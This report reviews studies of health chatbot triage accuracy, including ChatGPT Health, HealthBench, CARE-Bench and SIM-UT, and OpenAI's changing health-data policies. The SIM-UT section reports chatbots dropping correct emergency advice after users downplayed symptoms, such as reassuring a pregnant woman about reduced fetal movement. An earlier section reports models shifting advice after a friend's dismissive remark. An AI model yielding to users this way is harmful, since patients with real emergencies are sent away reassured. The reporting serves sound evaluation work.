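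The third reviewer also noticed how narrow the headline finding was. After the team added the four textbook emergencies, the reviewer wrote that ChatGPT seemed to perform "better than originally presented in emergency cases". The reviewer also noted that the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, because changing the patient's race or adding a friend's remark mostly made no difference. The team agreed with both points. It also dropped a title about "under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence" after the first reviewer objected that it had tested only one product.

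The authors kept their doubtful argument that if ChatGPT Health missed 51.6% of emergencies when it had clean clinical information, it was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages of real patients. Their own ketoacidosis results are evidence against this, since ChatGPT made five errors in 16 answers with full lab results and none when it had only the symptoms. But real patients also leave things out or describe them wrongly, which could easily make the advice worse, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

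### The same cases, six other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format of the questions mattered. Working in Sydney, they gave the plain version of all 60 vignettes to two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In this version, the patient was a White man, no friend made a remark, and he faced no obstacle to care. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia.

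They used four formats. The first was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept its wording but removed the rules about how to answer, so the model could reply freely. For the third, they rewrote each case as a patient might put it, keeping the same facts, and again allowed a free reply. The fourth used the same patient-style message but asked for only one letter in response. A physician checked the rewritten messages and had eight of them replaced, mostly because the rewording had changed how urgent the case sounded.

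| Format | Right on all 60 vignettes | Too little urgency on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84% | 21% |

The four emergency vignettes are two versions of the asthma attack and two of ketoacidosis, the same four that produced the 52%. The 17% in the first row is unrelated to the 17% from pooling Ramaswamy's six conditions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the emergency figure tripled when the models answered a patient's message in their own words. It fell by more than half when they had to answer the same message by choosing a letter.

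### Why "get seen today" counted as a miss

When the six models could answer freely, they typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check his blood sugar and ketones straight away, to see a clinician that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them.

That same-day advice falls between two levels of the four-level scale, "within 24 to 48 hours" (C) and "go to the emergency department now" (D). Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free answers, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if" clauses. They often scored the same-day advice as C, which counted as an error because the correct level was D. On these four vignettes, every free answer to the patient-style messages that was scored too low was scored C, and none told the patient to wait weeks or stay at home.

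About 60% of the free answers made going to the emergency department depend on information the model didn't yet have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. A single-message test has to score these first replies as if they were the final advice.

The free answers were not necessarily all fine. A patient with no ketone meter has to understand that being unable to check means going to hospital, which is a lot to ask of someone who is already ill. Fraile Navarro's team had one physician review a sample of the answers. Only two of those were about these symptoms-only emergencies, and for both the physician agreed that the model had advised level C and thought that advice was appropriate and safe.

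Ramaswamy had told NBC News that "any doctor" would send the asthma patient to an emergency department. The physician in Sydney disagreed with the emergency label. Part of the disagreement may come from the two versions of the case. The version with test results shows raised carbon dioxide, while the symptoms-only version describes a man who is wheezing but can still talk, with no measurements to show that he is getting worse.

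### Why Fraile Navarro's team narrowed its claim

The first version of the Sydney paper, from March, had a bolder title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. It was based on a smaller experiment that tested five models on 17 cases, which the team had written with the help of language models. Accuracy was about six percentage points higher with natural messages and free-form answers than with exam-style prompts.

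The asthma case gave the most dramatic result. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Google's two models showed the same pattern, while Anthropic's two were right in every run in both formats. Having to choose a letter appeared to have caused the failures.

When the team repeated the work on Ramaswamy's vignettes, the overall effect reversed, and patient-style messages with free-form answers did slightly worse than the original prompt. The researchers found several reasons for the difference. Their own ketoacidosis patient, who had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, was much more obviously ill than Ramaswamy's. They had also changed the background instructions and the answer format together, so they couldn't tell which had made the difference.

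The later experiment is also limited because the models produced a new answer for each format, so a different score could reflect a change in the advice or only in how the judges scored it. Having to pick a letter may also have made some models more cautious. The revised paper therefore says "not only model capability" instead of "not model capability" and withdraws the general claim that natural conversation corrects a model's triage.

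A follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the internal activity of three small open models to find where the format has its effect. While a model was processing the patient's story, the researchers could tell from this activity whether the case was an emergency, equally well in both formats. In two of the three models, that signal was much weaker at the point where the model chose its answer. Multiple choice made the smallest model less accurate and one of the larger ones more accurate. The study didn't include ChatGPT, and the models it tested are far smaller than the ones most people use.

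### What this establishes about the January product

The test's format clearly affects the emergency score, but it cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The best evidence is the asthma case with test results. Given the original prompt, the six models in the Sydney test sent that patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, given the same prompt, told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a mistake it made in 13 of the 16 variants.

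The asthma case without test results supports the same conclusion, though less consistently. Fraile Navarro's team gave GPT-5.2 all 16 of Ramaswamy's variants, and it chose the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health did so once. If the study's log is right, ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, which may partly explain the difference. But the six newer models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs of the plain version of this case.

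ChatGPT Health made one error on the plain versions of the four emergency vignettes, a rate of 25%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues considered this a better match for their 17% than the 52% was. But the 25% understates its error rate on these emergencies, because the plain version of the symptoms-only asthma case was the only one of that case's 16 variants it got right.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the problem too, choosing the emergency department in only 7 of the 16 asthma variants without test results. It was right in all eight ketoacidosis variants without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight with it. That is a much stronger sign of anchoring than any Ramaswamy's team found in ChatGPT Health, and it occurred in a real emergency rather than a borderline case.

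ChatGPT Health was otherwise about as accurate as the general models, answering correctly 80% of the time on the 60 plain vignettes, compared with their 82%. Marimuthu and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 85% from the same published answers plus those for the cases added during peer review. They collected no new answers from ChatGPT Health, so this is not a second test of the product. They also reported invented clinical details in 69% of its explanations, but that figure needs caution. They used a small language model to check the explanations, and it flagged any detail missing from the patient's message, including reasonable inferences such as how an illness might develop.

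In January, ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies, repeatedly underestimated one kind of asthma attack, and showed its suicide-crisis banner unpredictably. The two studies don't show how often it would have misjudged real emergencies, or how it performed when connected to a user's records. They also don't test OpenAI's main argument, that follow-up questions would have led to better advice. Fraile Navarro's team proposed testing this by writing the patient's replies in advance and letting the chatbot ask for them before giving advice.

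Follow-up questions might well have helped the patients who described only symptoms. Their absence is a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health in the case of the asthma patient with test results, because his first message already included his oxygen level, peak flow and carbon dioxide. The other six models recommended the emergency department from that message alone.

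## Other evidence on patients, clinicians and company tests

The February test gave ChatGPT Health one written message at a time and did not let it ask questions. Other researchers have studied clinicians using a language model in working clinics, asked members of the public to consult chatbots about invented illnesses, and simulated whole conversations. None of these studies used ChatGPT Health, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. But several measured things the February test did not, such as what real people tell a chatbot and what they do with its answer.

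### Penda Health: fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

The patient-care evidence OpenAI cited in January came from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, into its record system. As clinical officers type their notes, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can still ignore the advice.

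*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given a tool called AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

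Those are relative reductions. The published figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. The tool therefore prevented roughly one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The ratings were somewhat subjective, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

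In the first month with the tool, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings but didn't display them.

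Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The physicians also rated the notes, not the patients, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving care as much. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees were among the authors.

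In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

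The trial confirmed that the tool improved clinicians' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded. If patients didn't benefit, one reason may be that clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed. The experts considered 92% of those warnings safe and appropriate, and thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified.

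Treatment also rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told epocrates that the tool clearly improved some clinical decisions, but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients was "much more challenging".

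The trial finished in July 2025 but was not published until 26 June 2026, so only the more favourable of the two studies was public when OpenAI launched its hospital products in January 2026.

### The Oxford trial: good advice that people couldn't use

Two weeks before the ChatGPT Health test appeared, the same journal published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford. Bean's team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the reader. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions that might be responsible.

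Three groups had help from a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
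| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were better than people with one at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing the right level of care. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much wider for naming conditions than for choosing the level of care, partly because the models weren't very good at judging urgency.

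The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. One reason is that people left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The second loss was even larger. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and people without medical training had no good way to choose between them.

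The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were old by the time ChatGPT Health launched. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, and the trial cannot show how large the gap is now. But better medical knowledge alone would do little to close the gap, because the trial's models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time.

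Doctors are trained to get missing details from patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one. A test that gives a chatbot a finished case doesn't measure whether it can get those details from a patient.

Bean's team also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results in each scenario were a poor guide to real people's results. This is a reason for caution about the later tests that relied on simulated patients.

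### AMIE with 100 real patients

Google tested AMIE, its research chatbot for medical consultations, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro without additional medical training. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults with an upcoming urgent care appointment described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

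A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the advice seemed likely to cause harm. No chat had to be stopped, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE may also have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop, because the supervising physician spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any errors. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study provides almost no evidence of how AMIE would handle an emergency. The study also excluded mental health complaints and patients known to be pregnant.

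*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and that its first choice was right in 56%. Evaluators who did not know which answers were AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as good as the doctors' and its treatment plans similarly safe and appropriate. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, which is unsurprising because the doctors could examine the patients and read their records.

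However, the doctors had access to AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patients, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against. AMIE tended to be more accurate when the final diagnosis rested on the doctor's judgement alone than when a test or specialist had confirmed it. This influence could explain the difference, but the unconfirmed cases may simply have been easier.

Google did not release AMIE after the study, which was not designed to show that the system was ready for the public. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. The safety result also depended on a physician watching each chat, which would be impractical for a mass-market chatbot. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam called for larger, controlled studies. One of these, a nationwide randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included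 Health, is ongoing, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI relies heavily on HealthBench, its own test, to measure progress in health. The test contains 5,000 conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply and assigned points to each, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another language model checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

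Suppose a user writes that her father's speech was slurred for ten minutes but is now back to normal. The criteria and points below are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that brief symptoms can still signal a stroke | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks exactly when the symptoms began | +3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
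| Tells her to give him aspirin before he sees a doctor | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Score out of 20** | | **9 (45%)** | **10 (50%)** |

Reply A gets the father to hospital but includes advice that could worsen a brain bleed. Reply B avoids that mistake and scores slightly higher, even though it never tells the user to call an ambulance. A single score can hide a dangerous omission if the reply does well on several less important criteria, so the results for individual criteria are often more useful than the average.

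HealthBench's detailed criteria make it much closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam. But *PATIENTAGENTBENCH* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of the criteria can be reused across conversations, which makes the test hard to extend to new situations. The conversations are also fixed in advance, so HealthBench cannot show what happens after the user responds to the model's reply. A later version, HealthBench Professional, uses criteria that physicians agreed on together and deliberately includes harder cases.

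### OpenAI's June 2026 comparison with physicians

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI published new results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which it had made available to free ChatGPT users in May. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares the model's replies to health questions with replies by physicians, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and OpenAI's older models on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication.

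The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs or fail to ask for necessary information. These are the errors that matter most in triage, so the result is more relevant to patient safety than a high exam score.

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check ChatGPT's health answers in real use for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of answers with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That could be a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. ChatGPT receives so many health messages that even 0.3% would be a very large number of flawed answers. The monitors can also miss errors, and an answer can be factually correct but still fail to tell someone to go to hospital.

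A company's own tests can be good evidence that a new model is better than its last one, especially if the method stays the same. OpenAI can also study far more real conversations than outsiders can. But OpenAI chose the questions, the physicians and the standards for a good answer, and it uses physicians' feedback to improve the models as well as to test them. A model may therefore do better on the qualities OpenAI measures than on those it doesn't.

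The comparison with physicians is also limited because written replies are only a small part of a doctor's work. Doctors usually talk to patients, examine them and follow up. A model can write better answers than a physician without being safer for patients. The Oxford trial showed that it also matters whether people give the chatbot the right information and act on its advice. OpenAI's panel judged the answers but did not measure what a patient would have done next.

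### CARE-Bench: advice before the facts are in

In February, OpenAI defended ChatGPT Health mainly by saying that it is designed to ask follow-up questions. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026) tested whether models ask such questions when they should. The researchers adapted real medical questions and consultations into cases in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient for urgent care.

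The team tested 11 models at 269 such stages. It ran each test twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The results for four of the models show how misleading overall accuracy can be:

| Model | Right action, no instruction | Right action, with instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | False alarms, with instruction |
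|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 56% | 5 of 51 | 36 of 218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 62% | 7 of 51 | 18 of 218 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 64% | 12 of 51 | 18 of 218 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49% | 61% | 14 of 51 | 9 of 218 |

GPT-5.5 was the least accurate of the four with the instruction, but it also missed the fewest urgent cases and sent more people to urgent care unnecessarily. That may well be preferable for a chatbot used by the public. The larger MedGemma model missed more than a quarter of the urgent cases, although it was built for medicine.

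The models did worst when the right action was to ask for more information. On average, they asked only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it. Most often they told the patient to make a non-urgent appointment instead, which can end the conversation before the patient mentions the symptom that would have shown that the case was an emergency.

This weakens OpenAI's defence, though less than the percentages suggest. In one example from the study, a user says only that she feels dizzy. ChatGPT tells her to sit down, lists the symptoms that would need an ambulance, and ends with several useful questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person could easily miss the questions after so much other advice. A test that gives each reply a single label can't fully describe one that gives advice, lists warning signs and asks questions.

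CARE-Bench does not test a true conversation either. At each stage the model received everything the patient had said so far as one message, without its own earlier replies, so it could not revise them. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to help write the cases and classify the replies. They limited the length of each reply, which may have cut off some advice or questions.

### SIM-UT: talking a chatbot out of an emergency

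*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, October 2026) did test whether advice changes during a conversation. It examined three health chatbots on WhatsApp: one about hearing in South Africa, one for women with diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people for a breathing programme in India. Each ran on two models in turn. The South African and Kenyan chatbots used ChatGPT and MedGemma, and the Indian one used Claude and MedGemma. A language model simulated the users over more than 5,000 turns and often downplayed their symptoms.

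The chatbots often identified an emergency at first and then stopped treating it as one. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly told her that this needed urgent attention. She then said that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this "can be normal", although neither remark was a good reason to change its advice.

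In another case, a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant and had bled asked whether this was fine, since it had happened after sex and had stopped. The chatbot told her it was usually not a problem and ended the conversation. This is worse than failing to spot the emergency, because the user leaves thinking the chatbot has considered the danger and ruled it out.

The February study had tested something similar by adding a friend's dismissive remark to a single message. In borderline cases, the remark made ChatGPT Health much more likely to change its advice, and the researchers reported that slightly more than half of the changes were toward less urgent care. Patients may be much more persuasive over several messages, especially when they are frightened or can't afford to take the day off. They may also be grateful for the reassurance, so a company that relies on user ratings could easily miss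 the problem.

The developers fixed much of the problem. At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of the nine cases where the user played down the symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in every case, including one in which the woman with bleeding gave six reasons to wait. The South African chatbot improved less. In the case of a child who might have meningitis, it no longer agreed that the parent could wait until morning, but it still recommended only a visit to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

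Some of the failures came from the software around the model. The Kenyan system could end a conversation when a user said "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. In another case, a user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, but the system had already returned her to the main menu. Neither the chatbot nor staff saw the message, so a better model would not have helped her. Developers who build on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma have to test their whole product, however well the model scores.

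The figures for improvement are less reliable than the examples. The researchers added new cases between rounds, and an early fault in Kenya let information from one simulated user leak into the next user's conversation. The authors also include people from the company that makes the simulation software and from the organisations that run the chatbots. Mittal and colleagues report the problem for all three models, but their detailed examples come from Kenya and South Africa, where Claude was not used, so the evidence is stronger for ChatGPT and MedGemma than for Claude.

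### SAFE-Triage: when adding rules made things worse

Taking some decisions away from a chatbot is one way to make it more predictable. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in November 2026 with a framework they call SAFE-Triage. They compared GPT-5.2, the model behind OpenAI's hospital products in January, given detailed instructions, with a second tool. In that tool, a statistical model decided how urgent the case was from the answers to yes-or-no questions, and a language model wrote the text.

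The researchers used the records of 10,030 emergency department visits at an American hospital, where nurses had rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. GPT-5.2 rated urgency too low in 13% of cases, compared with 30% for the rule-based tool. It matched the nurse's rating exactly in 57% of cases, compared with 43% for the rule-based tool.

The rule-based tool was more consistent than GPT-5.2. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same urgency level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. But a tool that makes the same mistake every time is not safer than one that sometimes gets the answer right. These runs also did not test whether either tool sticks to its advice when a patient argues.

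Rules do not necessarily make chatbots less safe. SAFE-Triage replaced the model's judgement with cruder rules and treated any symptom missing from the record as absent, which would tend to make patients look healthier than they were. It also used an older language model for much of its text. In Kenya, rules helped when they protected the model's correct judgement by stopping the system from closing a conversation with an emergency still open.

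GPT-5.2 rated patients in the most urgent category, who may need immediate life-saving treatment, as less urgent 67% of the time, though almost always by only one level. The nurses had an advantage because they could see the patients and measure their vital signs. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.2 correctly identifies people who can safely stay at home.

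### Hospital and insurance work

These studies cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic were selling to hospitals and insurers. Penda's AI Consult is the closest to ChatGPT for Healthcare, but it checks a clinician's notes automatically, whereas a doctor has to decide to ask ChatGPT a question. Dose of AI's *the proof problem* (2026) reported in the spring that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI model outperformed emergency doctors at diagnosis. The Penda trial shows that a better diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to a better outcome.

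Neither these studies nor the benchmarks Anthropic cited in January tested prior authorization, so they can't show whether Claude applies an insurer's rules correctly, whether reviewers notice when it doesn't, or whether patients get their treatment sooner.

PatientAgentBench, from researchers at Amazon, tests whether an AI agent can book appointments and manage prescriptions for a simulated patient while watching for medical problems. Across 1,200 scenarios, the weakest of ten models passed the triage criteria 32% of the time and the strongest 88%. Agents often carried out an administrative request without first asking about the patient's symptoms.

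An agent can therefore book exactly the appointment a patient asked for and still endanger her if her symptoms mean she should be seen the same day. A hospital that measures only completed bookings would count that as a success.

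## March to December 2026: wider release, new rivals and a lawsuit

In March, Amazon, whose researchers built PatientAgentBench, began opening an assistant that books appointments for real patients to people outside its own clinics. Microsoft launched a rival to ChatGPT Health the same week. OpenAI did not open ChatGPT Health to American adults until 23 July, and by then it had dropped the rule that kept health conversations separate from the rest of ChatGPT. The day before that relaunch, a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI over medical advice that he says nearly killed him.

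### Amazon's assistant

Amazon announced Health AI on 21 January, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds AI Assistant to One Medical App*, though Becker's Hospital Review gave the date as 22 January. It was at first available only to members of One Medical, the clinic chain Amazon had bought for $3.9 billion. In March Amazon added the assistant to its website and shopping app. Customers still had to join a waitlist, so the headline of The Next Web's *Amazon’s Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) was premature. Amazon aimed to reach all US customers "in the coming weeks", according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Health AI agent is now on its website and app* (2026).

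Amazon's Health AI gets medical records through state health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share patient data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*. ChatGPT Health and Claude had users sign in to each provider's portal instead. Patients have less to remember with Amazon's method, but it can only find records from providers that take part in an exchange.

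The main difference from the January products is that Health AI can arrange care as well as recommend it. ChatGPT Health and Claude could advise users to see a doctor, but users then had to find one themselves. Health AI can book the appointment, help renew a prescription or connect users to a licensed clinician, and Prime members get some virtual care free. That leaves patients less to work out alone, which is where many people in the Oxford trial went wrong.

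But Amazon owns clinics that could profit from those appointments, so it has a commercial reason to recommend them. An assistant that is good at booking may also book a visit before asking enough about symptoms, as the agents in PatientAgentBench often did.

Healthcare Dive's report on the January launch included a warning from ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit that had named misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI's examples included wrong diagnoses, unnecessary tests and the promotion of poor medical supplies, the last of which is especially relevant to a retailer.

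### Microsoft's Copilot Health

Microsoft opened the waitlist for Copilot Health on 12 March. Copilot Health is a separate space inside Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the company planned to release it in phases, starting with English-speaking adults in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026).

Copilot Health combines data from more than 50 wearables and health apps, medical records supplied by HealthEx, and lab results from Function. Pennic wrote in *Microsoft Launches Copilot Health, Integrates Apple Health, Oura, and 50,000 EHRs* (2026) that the records come from more than 50,000 hospitals, but the United States has only about 6,000. Epstein Becker Green's *Microsoft Copilot Health* (2026) more plausibly describes the sources as "hospitals and provider organizations", which would include clinics and doctors' practices.

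Copilot Health differs from the January products mainly in its long list of compatible wearables. ChatGPT could use data from an Oura ring only if the ring passed it to Apple Health, which requires an iPhone. Otherwise Copilot Health is very similar to its rivals. It uses HealthEx, which was already fetching records for Claude, and Function, which already worked with both Claude and ChatGPT Health. A patient who links the same hospital to Claude and Copilot goes through HealthEx both times. The companies therefore compete less on access to records than on their models and on what they promise to do with the data.

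Microsoft's promises were similar to those OpenAI made in January. Microsoft said it isolated health data, did not train models on it, and did not intend the product to diagnose or treat anyone, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot Health 'Hub' to Access and Interpret All Users' Health* (2026).

Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*, presented the launch as part of a race to become the "front door" for consumer healthcare. Among Americans who used AI for health information in January, 84% used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini, according to a survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Gemini came second even though it could not connect to medical records at the time, which suggests that many people choose the chatbot they already have.

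Google followed MedGemma 1.5 with MedGemma 2 for developers and was testing AMIE in a nationwide study. Anthropic tightened its rules on human review of Claude's medical and insurance recommendations.

### Why OpenAI gave up the separate space

OpenAI's relaunched product, Health in ChatGPT, opened on 23 July to logged-in users in the United States aged 18 and over with free or paid personal plans. It worked on the web and on iPhones. OpenAI had dropped the waitlist, but people in countries such as Canada, who had been able to join it in January, were no longer eligible.

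OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that among people with access to the January version, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside its separate space. "What we heard from users was that this really wasn't working," a member of the product team told reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare. The same person said that more than 70% of *users* still had health conversations in the main chat, which is a different statistic. OpenAI's written version is probably correct.

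OpenAI concluded that moving to a separate space was unnecessary. That is plausible, since people don't decide whether a question is about health before they type it. But the figure doesn't show why testers stayed in the main chat. Some may have forgotten that the space existed, or asked only for a recipe, and others may not have wanted ChatGPT to look at their records for that question.

Since July, users have been able to let ChatGPT draw on their connected data in any chat. Someone on a kidney diet can ask for a recipe and get a suitable one without explaining the diet again. Users can also type "@Health" to make sure ChatGPT considers their data.

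OpenAI also added a step that addresses part of the missing-data problem. After connecting their records, users can review their conditions and medications, remove outdated entries and add their family history. A user who forgot to link the clinic that prescribed her statin can enter the drug herself, but she is much less likely to remember an old cholesterol result.

Users can connect ChatGPT to their records from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle systems, from Function, and from the One Medical clinics owned by Amazon, a rival of OpenAI. Fitness apps now connect to ChatGPT mostly through the phone's built-in health data, and some of their scores don't transfer.

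From 28 September, users could select a chart or record and get an explanation without typing a question, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT can also send updates when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend in the user's phone data. Software that monitors someone's data and sends unprompted updates is harder to describe as a reference tool than software that only answers questions, which could matter in the dispute over medical-device law.

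By late 2026 OpenAI was extending Health to Android, its desktop app and "dots", agents that keep working between conversations.

The number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week rose by about 30% between January and July, from 230 million to more than 300 million. These figures don't measure use of the new product, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include the number of people who had connected their records.

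### How the data rules changed

OpenAI changed its rules in July and again in the autumn. The latest rules are on its help page *Health in ChatGPT* and in the privacy notice dated 19 November.

| | January | 23 July | By 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Only in the separate space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Permission | ChatGPT could use connected data automatically in that space | ChatGPT asks before each use, by default | Follows the user's general setting for plugins; the default is "Allow low-risk actions" |
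| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the space | Can inform other chats | Can inform other chats |
| Training on the synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Possible, depending on the user's settings |
| Targeting advertisements | No use of records or conversations | No use of records or of conversations that use them | No use of records; no stated rule for conversations |

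The July rules were a reasonable compromise. Users lost the separation between health and everything else, but ChatGPT now asked permission before looking at their records, which it had not done inside the old space. OpenAI also promised to delete synced data from its own systems within 30 days after a user disconnects an account. It added checks for when ChatGPT might pass health details to another app, for example when sending a training plan to a running partner.

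In September OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT no longer asks for permission each time. The new default, "Allow low-risk actions", sits above "Allow read actions" in a four-level permission menu, so ChatGPT can presumably read a record without asking. A user who wants the July protection has to select "Always ask" in the menu.

The change on training is more serious. In an earlier version of *Health in ChatGPT*, written after the September update, OpenAI still promised not to train on conversations that used connected data, whatever the user's settings. By 19 November it had reversed this, explaining that it wanted to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Users who object have to turn off "Improve the model for everyone", a setting that also applies to their other conversations.

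OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced records themselves, but this protects less than it seems to. If a user asks how her cholesterol is trending, ChatGPT's answer will probably repeat the results and dates from her record. That answer is part of the conversation, which OpenAI's new rule covers along with "content derived from that data". People are also most likely to ask about the most sensitive facts in their records.

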